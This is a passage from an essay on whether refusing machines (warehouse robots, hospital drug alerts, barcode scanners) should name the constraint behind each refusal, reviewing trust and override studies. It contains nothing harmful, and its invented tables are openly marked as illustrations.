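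### What naming the constraint can still add

The surveys of bypassed machines mostly concern people who understood what they were doing. But some people bypass a safeguard because they misunderstand the stop, as at Illiopolis, where the operator probably mistook a working interlock for a faulty valve. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for designers, says that bypassing is usually intentional, but that people occasionally do it because they know of no other solution. It says good advice from the manufacturer should considerably reduce the incentive. None of the surveys compared a clearer message with a better safeguard, so they can't show how many bypasses each would prevent.

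Naming the constraint also helps whoever does the redesign. Suppose the warehouse robot refuses 140 requests in a month. If it logs the constraint behind each refusal, and not only the refusal, the manager might find that 90 were for the shut door at bay 4, 35 for the load limit and 15 for a person in the robot's path. The manager could then change the hours when the door is shut and order goods in smaller crates. The 15 refusals for people in the way should probably stay. A constraint that often blocks work may be badly designed, or it may be preventing accidents, and the manager can't tell which from the count alone.

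The robot could keep this log without telling the user anything, so the benefit to designers supports recording the constraint more than announcing it. Announcing it still lets users report a faulty door sensor when they can see that the door is open, whereas the log would only record another refusal because the door was shut.

Logs can also be incomplete, because a safeguard stops producing refusals once someone disables it. The constraint that obstructs the work most may therefore be missing from the log. A drop from 90 door refusals to none could mean that the new schedule works or that somebody has defeated the sensor. DGUV recommends that control systems monitor safeguards where appropriate, and that manufacturers' service staff report any bypasses they find to the design department. Operators don't always volunteer the information. In the 2006 study, 30% sometimes concealed a fault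 and cleared it themselves.

Some constraints cannot safely be changed. A warehouse can buy smaller crates or a stronger robot, but it should not raise the load limit of an arm that can safely lift only 50 kg. Even when a better guard or a new operating mode is possible, it may take months to arrive, and people have to work with the existing machine until then.

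## Whether explanations raise trust, and whether that trust is deserved

People who work beside the same machine for months see it refuse many times, and each refusal affects whether they believe the next one. Advocates of naming the constraint expect a good reason to make later refusals easier to believe, and several experiments suggest that explanations do raise trust. It is harder to determine whether the machine deserves that extra trust.

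### A robot that was too busy to help

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *When Robots Say No*, which is a separate study from the benchmark of the same name that supplied the dolly reply. Thirty-eight people played a computer game in which they searched a burning building with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Between shared fires, the robot searched by itself and was sometimes out of sight.

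Halfway through the game, each player called the robot to a shared fire, and it did not come for 30 seconds. Half the players received the message "I'm busy." The other half were told that the robot couldn't come right now and given the reason, "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both versions the robot was helping someone out of the building, but the player couldn't see this. The rest of the game was the same for everyone.

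Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points during the game:

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Has to help someone evacuate first | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. Trust fell by 3.85 points without it and 3.21 with it, which Webb and colleagues regard as comparable. Most of the benefit came later, so measuring trust only at the moment of refusal would have missed it. Players who knew the reason regained 3.15 of the 3.21 points they had lost, while the others regained only about half of their loss. The difference between the groups at the end was statistically significant.

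Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a rejection and only later think about whether it made sense. It may also matter that the reason implied a promise. The word "first" meant that the robot would come afterwards, and it did. Players who read "I'm busy" had no such promise to check against what the robot did next.

A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, is much less favourable to explanations. Average scores fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 in the group that heard the explanation. Webb and colleagues count this in favour of the explanation because only the larger drop was statistically significant. But the drops differ by only about half a point, and their p-values (0.047 and 0.090) fall on either side of the usual threshold. The right test would compare the two drops directly, and the paper doesn't include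 one. On two questions, about the robot's integrity and whether it acted as part of the team, ratings rose with the explanation and fell without it. Perhaps the explanation improved players' opinion of the robot's motives without changing their opinion of much else.

The messages also differed in more than the reason. "I'm busy" is curt, while the 18-word alternative sounds more considerate and hints at when the robot will be free. Both messages give a reason of sorts, since "I'm busy" indicates a competing priority without identifying it, but only the alternative gives a specific one. This makes the experiment more relevant to naming the constraint than it first appears. A third message, such as "I can't come right now, I need to finish something else first", would have helped to separate the effect of the specific reason from the effects of the tone and the hint about timing.

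The robot's reason was also unusually easy to accept, since few players would object to a robot rescuing someone from a fire. People may be slower to forgive a refusal that cites a load limit or a rule about which rooms a robot may enter. With only 19 players in each group, even the main result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

### Reasons taken from the robot's rules

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, studied a robot whose reasons for acting were rules. The robot is shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. Although it could walk out with both, its rule against taking things it hasn't paid for outranks its rule to bring everything the person wants, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

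Eighty-nine people each read five short conversations in which a human questions the robot afterwards. When the human asks why it did not leave with everything, the robot answers in one of three ways. In the shallow version, it says that the alternative would have broken more important rules. In the plain-English version, it also answers follow-up questions and explains that leaving with glasses it hadn't bought would be worse than leaving without the watch. The third version gives the same information in barely translated logic, with rules such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

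People then rated how much they trusted the robot to obey norms in a principled way. The plain-English version scored significantly higher than the garbled one (p = 0.004). Its advantage over the shallow answer was less certain (p = 0.060), although the paper's conclusion treats both comparisons as confirmed. The plain-English version was clearly better than both others at making people feel they understood how the robot makes decisions.

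This modestly supports naming the rule, which seems to help people understand the robot and may help them trust it. But the garbled version also named the rules, and the study found no significant difference between it and the shallow answer, which named none. Naming the exact constraint may therefore help no more than a vague answer if people can't read the explanation.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes a larger set of experiments, with 3,596 participants, on robots that have to break one norm to keep another. It distinguishes an explanation of why the robot acted from a justification, which also identifies the norm or value the action upheld. The paper reports that justifications did more to restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who disagreed with its choice. These people still blamed the robot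 for breaking the norm, but they gave it credit for being able to make trustworthy decisions in general.

That is encouraging in a case like that of a nurse robot that leaves one patient without water to attend to another, because the patient's family may accept that the robot had a proper reason even if they disagree with its decision. Trust in the robot can therefore recover while people still think it did the wrong thing, so a recovery in trust is poor evidence that they consider the refusal correct.

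### Explaining before or after a failure

A robot can sometimes predict that it will fail and decline to try. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations given before a predicted failure with explanations given afterwards. The researchers filmed a robot that had to pick a screw out of a bin and put it in a caddy, a small tray for gearbox parts. An experimenter emptied the bin, moved it, or put the caddy out of reach. Each of 186 people watched three videos, one with each style of message, then rated their trust in the robot and chose the cause of the failure from a list.

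| Robot's message | Trust (out of 7) | Identified the empty bin | Identified the moved bin | Identified the distant caddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only that it could not complete its task | 3.66 | 24% | 59% | 33% |
| Names the failed step, after failing | 4.08 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| Names the cause, before trying a step likely to fail | 4.47 | 63% | 73% | 81% |

All the differences in trust were statistically significant. The early message is the closest to a refusal, and 127 of the 186 participants preferred it. However, it differed from the later one in both timing and content, so the study can't show how much each contributed to trust. The diagnoses suggest that content mattered a good deal, since being told the cause helps a viewer work out that the caddy was too far away, and it isn't obvious that being told sooner would.

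The robot gave the two later messages at the same stage, but viewers rated the timing of the more informative one as more appropriate (4.35 out of 7, against 3.76). If people's opinion of a message's content can influence their opinion of its timing, it can presumably influence their answers about trust too, even if they have learned nothing about the robot's reliability.

An explanation can raise trust overall while giving many people the wrong idea about what happened. In the middle row of the table, the bin was empty, and the robot reported that it could not pick the screw because it was not able to detect it. About 52% of viewers who got this message wrongly concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot had failed to see them, compared with only 5% of those who got no reason. Yet across the three kinds of failure, messages of this type raised trust compared with giving no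 reason. LeMasurier and colleagues don't report trust separately for the people the message misled, so we can't tell whether they trusted the robot more.

### Reasons people find hard to believe

An explanation can also make people suspicious. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) studied "phantom costs", the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. Participants read about a person or a robot offering them a cookie, in some cases with $2 for eating it. The stranger's explanation was that it had cookies left over from eating with friends.

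The 292 participants in the analysis found this reason fairly plausible from a person (5.45 out of 7) and implausible from a robot (2.75). The less plausible someone found the reason, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the agent, and the less likely they were to take the cookie. The study measured plausibility but didn't vary it, so existing distrust of the robot could instead have made people less willing to believe its reason. An offer of money for eating a cookie is also very different from a refusal to lift a crate.

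Still, refusals could easily run into the same problem, because a true reason isn't always plausible. Suppose someone has left a toolbox inside a crate that is supposed to be empty. The robot's report that the crate weighs 60 kg is correct but sounds absurd, while a false report of a low battery would sound ordinary. A designer who chose messages for their plausibility would prefer the false one. It would be better for the robot to add a question that lets the supervisor check whether the crate is loaded or the scale is faulty: "My scale reads 60 kg. Is there anything inside?"

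### When an explanation excuses errors

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) gives the classic reason to worry about explanations. In three studies, students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. That explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

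A designer would want an explanation to raise trust in a reliable aid, since people had been too quick to give up on it. But the same explanation also preserved trust in aids that didn't deserve it. An error is probably less alarming when people have heard a reason for it, even if the reason doesn't help them spot the next one. A warehouse robot could explain its wrong refusals by saying that "sensors sometimes misread". If it said instead that its scale reads too high when the floor slopes, the supervisor would know which refusals to doubt.

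Misleading explanations have a similar effect when people can't judge the work for themselves. In an experiment reported in *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system on a task whose results were hard to assess. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations with the system's predictions rated their trust significantly higher than those who saw only the predictions. People facing a refusal are often in the same position. The operator at Illiopolis could not see into the reactor, for example, and a supervisor can't feel the strain on a robot's arm.

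But explanations don't always have this effect. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) of very different accuracy. Adding an explanation never raised reported trust. It lowered trust in the classifier with 97% accuracy and made no difference to trust in the one with 3%, which people distrusted whatever the explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how an AI had predicted whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

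People may resist a bad explanation more easily when they can compare it with their own opinion. Most people have some feeling about whether a song could win Eurovision, and almost anyone would notice a program that is wrong 97% of the time. If so, explanations are most likely to create undeserved trust when only the machine can measure the constraint.

### Empty explanations

Psychologists call reasons that contain no information "placebic". The evacuation robot's "because I am a robot" is an example. If such a reason raises trust as much as a real one, some of the trust in the experiments above may come from the word "because" and not from the explanation's content.

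The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached people who were about to use a library copier and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies", and others "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

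| Favour | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with the empty reason | Agreed with the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for big ones. Langer and colleagues conclude that people respond automatically to the form of a request when the favour is small, and start to consider the reason when agreeing would be more of an inconvenience.

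The experiment is famous but small. Each percentage comes from 15 to 25 people, and the effect of the empty reason is that 14 people out of 15 agreed instead of 9. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistical critique, combines both sizes of favour and finds that 37.5% agreed with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. The 12.5-point difference between the empty reason and no reason has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The critique also cites a 1985 series of experiments by Folkes that failed to reproduce the original result, although Folkes used different wording.

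Even if the original pattern is correct, it gives designers little reason to rely on empty explanations for refusals that matter. By Langer and colleagues' account, people might be satisfied with "for safety reasons" when accepting a robot's refusal is a small favour, such as waiting five seconds. For a big favour, such as walking to the far end of the warehouse for a dolly, they would want to know whether the reason is any good.

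Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in software. They asked 30 people, all with a background in computing, to use an app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones that described how the app used her age, weight and goals, and how certain the system was.

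Most trust ratings were higher with either kind of explanation than with none, and empty explanations often scored the same as real ones. But six of the ten people given real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with three of the ten given empty ones.

The explanations may also have affected what people chose. The app recommended a salad for the mother's lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations picked it, while four of ten did in each of the other groups. The supposedly empty explanation included a promise that the recommendation would produce the best result. All four people who followed it said they wanted the best result for her, so they were acting on that promise as well as on the word "because". With ten people in each group, Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically.

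Later research is mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) mentions one study in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. It also reports that people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. The chess result is more useful to designers, because an empty explanation might score as well as a real one on a trust questionnaire without telling the user what to do next, such as splitting the crate into two loads.

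Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones, not just with silence. None of the refusal experiments described here used empty explanations properly matched to the real ones in length and tone. Kasenberg and colleagues came closest with their shallow answer, and that was the comparison in which the benefit to trust was uncertain.

### What would show that the trust is deserved

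Trust in an agent's refusals is calibrated if it rises after right refusals and falls after wrong ones. To test whether explanations help with this, an experiment needs both kinds of refusal, with and without a reason. Some invented trust ratings out of 7 show why both are necessary:

| Robot's reply | After right refusals | After wrong refusals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
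| A persuasive reason that nobody can check | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| A reason that people can check | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The persuasive reason raises trust by 1.5 points whether or not the robot is right, so people trust the robot more but are no better at telling right refusals from wrong ones. The checkable reason widens the gap between trust after right refusals and trust after wrong ones. An experiment that included only right refusals would produce only the "After right refusals" column, and the two explanations would look equally good.

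None of these experiments on refusals can show whether explanations help people notice a wrong refusal. In Webb and colleagues' game, the robot always had an evacuee to help. Players couldn't see the evacuee, so the message would presumably have restored just as much trust if it had been false. The crate survey used only clearly risky orders, so its high ratings for refusal came from cases where refusing was right. Kasenberg and colleagues' software assumes that the robot has already made the best choice under its rules, so it never checks whether the alternative was better. LeMasurier and colleagues' robot reported only real problems.

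People's trust in a robot responds to its performance when they can see the result. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot made a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after it failed. The robot also looked glad when it succeeded, so the rise wasn't due purely to its performance. A wrong refusal, however, is much harder to recognise than a failed delivery.

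The closest thing to a proper test is an experiment described in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023). People went on three missions with a robot that surveyed places for danger and advised them whether each was safe. One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera and missed any threat it needed the camera to detect. Each version gave its conclusion alone, with its level of confidence, or with what its sensors had found.

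People using the faulty robot made better decisions when its explanations were better. Supporters of naming the constraint need results like this, because the explanations seem to have helped people work around the robot's mistakes. People gave the reliable robot better ratings but didn't necessarily make better decisions with it. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends testing explanations with both a trust questionnaire and a measure of behaviour, such as whether people comply with the robot or rely on it.

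The same paper argues that people should calibrate their trust in a robot's individual functions as well as in the robot as a whole. Naming the constraint could help them do this, since a supervisor who traces a refusal to a faulty scale has no new reason to doubt that the robot can detect people. After a bare refusal, the supervisor could only distrust the robot in general.

Webb and colleagues' game could fairly easily be adapted to test refusals. The robot would be helping a real evacuee in half the games, and in the other half it would have mistaken a coat on a chair for a person. Some players would get only the message, and others would also see the picture from the robot's camera. If the picture helps players calibrate their trust, those who see the coat should trust the robot less and call it back sooner, while those who see a person should be willing to wait.

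Players would need to see the picture, or learn the truth later, to recognize a wrong refusal, because it usually leaves no evidence. Everyone notices when a robot lifts a crate that is too heavy and drops it. But if the robot refuses a crate it could have lifted, the supervisor fetches the dolly, the crate arrives safely, and the refusal looks sensible, so the undiscovered mistake can't lower the supervisor's trust.

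## Whether explanations change overrides and workarounds

An explanation can improve what people think of a robot without changing what they do. So to find out whether naming the constraint prevents accidents, researchers have to record what people do after the refusal. A few have done this with robots, but most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where software logs the alerts that doctors override.

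### A robot that protests

In experiments by Briggs and Scheutz, which Briggs and colleagues summarise, people told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of coloured drink cans. The robot was just finishing building the red tower when they first met it. It knocked over the other towers without complaint but protested when ordered to knock over the red one. If the person insisted, it kept protesting and eventually showed signs of distress. It gave in after three repeated requests.

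When the robot protested, nearly everyone who still had other towers left sent it to one of those. People who came back to the red tower usually repeated the order, but roughly a third to a half of them stopped before the robot gave in. The effect appeared regardless of whether the robot had built the tower, whether it looked human, and whether it protested in speech or text.

A robot's protest can therefore stop people even when they could override it by repeating the command. The experiments are weaker evidence about the value of giving a reason, because the robot also showed distress and some people may have stopped out of sympathy. Participants also lost very little by leaving a tower of cans standing, whereas a supervisor who needs a crate moved would lose more by stopping. It is also unclear whether the people who stopped were right to, since knocking over the tower would have endangered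 nobody.

### Telling people how and telling them why

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) studied a disagreement in which the robot did have the better plan. In an online task, 151 people each worked with a robot to carry a table out of a room. They could turn the table either way, but only one direction left the robot facing the door, so that its sensors could detect the exit. The task made the other direction look shorter. If the person and the robot tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it didn't move, so the person was blocked much as they would be by a refusal.

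The robot estimated how willing each person was to change direction, and it gave way to people who seemed unlikely to. In two of the three versions, it could also speak:

| Robot's message | People who switched to the better direction |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The instruction did significantly better than either alternative, and people trusted the robot about as much as when it was silent. After the "I think" message, 79% of people switched, compared with 60% when the robot was silent. That difference was not statistically significant, although with roughly 50 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe this message as telling people why the robot was acting as it did. They advise using such messages judiciously,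 because many participants doubted that the robot was telling the truth. One wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot dropped the words "I think" and 90% switched, which was not significantly more than 79%. Several people still thought the robot was wrong.

But "I think I know the best way" is hardly a reason, because people have to trust the robot's competence and have nothing to check. The robot never mentioned its specific constraint, which was that it couldn't see the door properly from the wrong side of the table. One participant who had heard only the instruction guessed this anyway, writing that "it wanted to see the doorway". Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their result with Koo and colleagues' driving simulator study, where people who heard "Obstacle ahead" could check by looking at the road. Their experiment is good evidence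 against giving reasons that people can't verify, but it didn't test naming the constraint.

The success of the instruction fits what Khanna and colleagues found with the shelf-filling robot: people need to know what to do next. "Let's rotate the table clockwise" works as a release condition because the table will move once the person turns it that way. However, the robot in this experiment was always right, and people might have followed a wrong instruction just as readily. "I can't see the door from this side, so let's rotate the table clockwise" would give them the next step and a way to notice a mistake.

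### Overrides by doctors who had the reason

Drug alerts usually name the constraint. A doctor who tries to prescribe two drugs that interact badly normally sees an alert that names both drugs and their interaction. If specific reasons were enough to prevent wrong overrides, such overrides should be rare in hospitals.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug-interaction alerts at 36 primary-care practices in the Boston area from 2009 to 2011. The practices' parent organisation had already removed many of the less useful alerts. The remaining alerts named the interaction and often recommended what to do about it, but prescribers still overrode about 60% of the 24,849 alerts.

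The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 158 of these 496 overrides inappropriate. In 45 of the 158, the drug combination put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. Prescribers who override less often may make fewer such mistakes, so the rate may not apply to all prescribers.

Many of the other 338 overrides were acceptable only if the prescriber then took some precaution. In 121 cases the prescriber selected "will monitor as recommended", but patients' records showed that the monitoring was done in only 43 of them. Prescribers carried out the intended action after 214 of the 338 overrides, so only 43% of all 496 overrides were both justified and followed through. These prescribers had evidently read enough of the alert to choose a sensible answer, even though many didn't act on it.

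The reasons doctors enter can also be useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Doctors selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.4%, they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a doctor overrode the alert. They typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

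Two pharmacists compared 307 of the doctors' overrides with the patients' records and judged 244 (79%) appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of most kinds of alert, although almost 80% of all alerts were about duplicate drugs. Weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each kind raises the share judged appropriate to about 87%. Allergy alerts were a worrying exception, as the pharmacists approved only 23 of 37 overrides for allergies already on record and 16 of 37 for newly recorded ones.

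Asking doctors for their reason for overriding an alert reveals little if the system accepts any answer and nobody reads it. A doctor who types "Gjgfh" may have a good reason, and one who selects "will monitor as recommended" may never do the monitoring.

### Why a low override rate is the wrong goal

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Because this share varies so much, a hospital can't tell from its override rate alone whether its doctors are making mistakes.

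A wrong override defeats a refusal that was right, and a right override corrects a refusal that was wrong. A better message should prevent wrong overrides while blocking as few right ones as possible. The agent that refuses 68 of 1,000 requests, 19 of them rightly and 49 wrongly, shows how far this can differ from reducing the override rate. The numbers of overrides below are invented:

| Design | Wrong overrides (out of 19) | Right overrides (out of 49) | Harmless requests still blocked | Override rate |
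|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 12 | 28 | 21 | 59% |
| Constraint named | 4 | 40 | 9 | 65% |
| Hard stop | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0% |

Naming the constraint prevents 8 of the 12 wrong overrides and blocks no right ones. It also leads to 12 more right overrides, because people can recognise more of the agent's mistakes. This raises the override rate, so a manager who judged the three designs by that rate alone would rank this one worst.

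The hard stop prevents every wrong override, but also 28 right ones that people would have made after a bare refusal. Compared with naming the constraint, it prevents 4 more wrong overrides and leaves 40 more harmless requests blocked, so it is the better choice only if a wrong override is at least ten times as bad as a blocked request. That could well be true of a valve that releases flammable vapour, but probably not of a robot that might scratch a table.

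### The hard stop that delayed treatment

A hospital trial led by Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania, published in 2010, found both effects of a hard stop. The blood thinner warfarin is much more likely to cause bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom's team added what they called a "nearly hard stop" to the ordering software. It blocked the combination unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. A control group kept the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened.

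Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders produced 342 alerts. A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four came to harm. The board had originally rejected the study because it thought the stop was so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave other patients without it.

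The trial's main measure had the same weakness as an override rate, because a doctor who gave up on a necessary antibiotic counted as a success. Some patients need both drugs, and about 300 a year were receiving them at two of the university's hospitals. The researchers found the delays only because they were also monitoring for unintended consequences.

A companion trial of a gentler intervention, reported in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested alerts about prescribing warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs). One group of clinicians received a standard passive alert. The other received an alert that required a response and, according to the registry entry (Veeva, *warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*), asked for a reason for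 any override. Clinicians refrained from reordering the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The two trials suggest that making an override difficult has much more effect than asking people to justify it, though the comparison is rough because the drugs and the control groups differed. Neither trial set out to vary how well the alert explained the danger, so we don't know whether a clearer message would have prevented the delays. A message that told doctors how to get an urgent order through could plausibly have helped.

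Hard stops also seem to work best when they are uncommon. In a review of hard stops described by TechTarget, one study attributed their acceptance partly to their low frequency. A hard stop makes it more important for the robot to name someone who can help, as in "Load limit exceeded, ask maintenance for the 80 kg lift".

### Testing a better alert

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported that alerts improved prescribing. Alerts can change what doctors do, but researchers need to compare two versions of an alert to learn whether its content matters.

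Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014), in *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, tested redesigned alerts with 20 prescribers from a medical centre for US military veterans. Each prescriber worked through three invented patient cases with the centre's usual alerts and, at least two weeks before or after, with the redesigned ones. The new alerts put the warnings in a table, showed each only once, and fitted them all on the screen. They also gave more of the reason for a warning. For an allergy, they listed the symptoms of the patient's earlier reaction, and for poor kidney function they explained the risk and named the drugs to avoid.

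With the new alerts, the median number of prescribing errors fell from 4 to 2, out of a possible 11. Russ and colleagues counted both dismissing a valid alert and obeying an inappropriate one as errors. This is the right kind of measure for refusals, because prescribers couldn't improve their score just by overriding less. The median time spent on the alerts also fell, from 85 to 56 seconds in the scenario that measured speed, so more informative messages evidently don't have to take longer to deal with.

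The improvement can't be credited to the reasons alone, because the researchers changed several things at once. With the old design, six prescribers missed a total of 19 alerts because they didn't scroll down to see them. Two of those alerts warned of critical interactions. The new design made every alert visible, which could account for part of the improvement. The study was also small, and the prescribers knew that the patients were fictitious.

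Repeating an alert did little good. The old software displayed most alerts a second time before the prescriber signed the order. Four prescribers switched to a correct action after seeing the alert again, but three switched to an incorrect one. A robot that answers every repeated command with the same sentence may do no better.

People's opinions again didn't match their performance. The prescribers rated themselves about the same with both designs, even though they made half as many errors with the new one.

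A much larger trial shows how an alert can change decisions even when doctors override it most of the time. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert explained its trigger, displayed relevant clinical information, linked to treatment guidelines and offered a prescription ready to sign. Doctors could accept the alert, defer it to the next visit, or override it by giving a reason. They overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6% of the time.

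But doctors who saw the alert placed orders in line with its recommendations more often than doctors who did not (49.9% compared with 34.6%). Many had apparently read the alert, closed it and acted later. The most common reason for an override was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", a sensible step before prescribing. The software would have logged an override even if the doctor took a second reading five minutes later and then prescribed the recommended drug. The control group saw no alert, so the trial supports the alert as a whole but can't isolate the effect of its explanation.

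### Workarounds with barcode scanners

Unlike an override, a workaround may leave no record. Hospitals use barcode systems to check that each patient gets the right drug. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and the system raises an alert if they don't match the order.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, observed and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings and analysed override logs from five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They identified 31 probable causes of workarounds. Wristbands were chewed or soaked, labels reminding staff to scan the barcode sometimes covered it, batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms. Sometimes a pharmacy sent a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg order, or a nurse did not want to wake a sleeping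 patient.

In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they recorded. The logs contain a usable reason for 31,772 of these overrides:

| Reason in the log | Medication overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The barcode would not scan, cause unspecified | 24,620 | 77% |
| The drug's barcode was missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 16% |
| All other reasons | 2,090 | 7% |

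For more than three-quarters of the overrides, nobody could tell from the log whether the fault lay with the barcode, the scanner or something else. If the device named the constraint, such as "barcode damaged" or "no connection", the nurse would know whether to ask for a new label or find another scanner, and the hospital would learn which problem to fix. But a nurse whose patient was waiting for a drug with a torn label would probably still override.

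These logs probably undercount some motives. Nurses recorded 35 medication overrides because scanning was slower or harder than another method, and only 3 because they saw no need to scan. Few people would volunteer either reason in a system their managers can read. Koppel and colleagues warn that the logs can be used to identify causes but not to estimate how common they are.

These problems have persisted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises a Norwegian study in which observers watched 44 nurses give 884 medications and saw deviations from the hospital's barcode policy in more than half of their observations. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, found that materials, system design and the work environment were reported only as barriers. A better message would not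 remove most of these barriers, because the nurses already know that the label won't scan or the cart won't fit through the door.

### Sorting cases by motive

Whether naming the constraint can prevent an override depends on why the person wants to override. They may have misread the stop, they may disagree with it, or they may understand and accept it but gain something by ignoring it. Someone who wants to know which motive is at work could go through three steps:

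1. Tell the person exactly what stopped the machine. If they had misread the stop, they will now withdraw the request or correct it.
2. If they still want to go ahead, ask what makes the refusal wrong in this case. If they disagree with it, they should be able to give a fact that somebody can check.
3. If they have no such fact, make complying as quick and easy as overriding. If they were trying to save time or effort, they will now comply.

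The order matters because people have to know what a constraint is before they can properly disagree with it or knowingly ignore it. After an accident, investigators would have to estimate the answers, and the Saudi and Boston records show that they shouldn't rely only on the reason the person gave at the time.

Three supervisors might respond to the same refusal to lift a 60 kg crate in different ways:

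| Motive | What the supervisor thinks | What "60 kg, limit 50" should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The robot has frozen and needs a restart | Prevent the override |
| Disagreement | The crate is empty, so the scale must be faulty | Prevent the override if the scale is right, and support it if the scale is wrong |
| Gain | The crate is too heavy, but the dolly is at the far end of the warehouse | Very little |

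Naming the constraint should help most when people misread a refusal. The operator at Illiopolis, for example, probably thought the valve was broken. In a related case, prescribers in Russ and colleagues' study missed alerts and so never saw the constraint. People can also misread the controls, which a better reason won't correct. In the same study, 12 of the 20 prescribers said they meant to cancel a drug but did not press the final button. The redesigned alerts caused a new mistake, with two prescribers cancelling orders they wanted to place. In Samal and colleagues' trial, doctors apparently ordered prescriptions for four patients by accident through the alert or its paperwork. One patient noticed an unfamiliar blood-pressure drug on the list after the visit.

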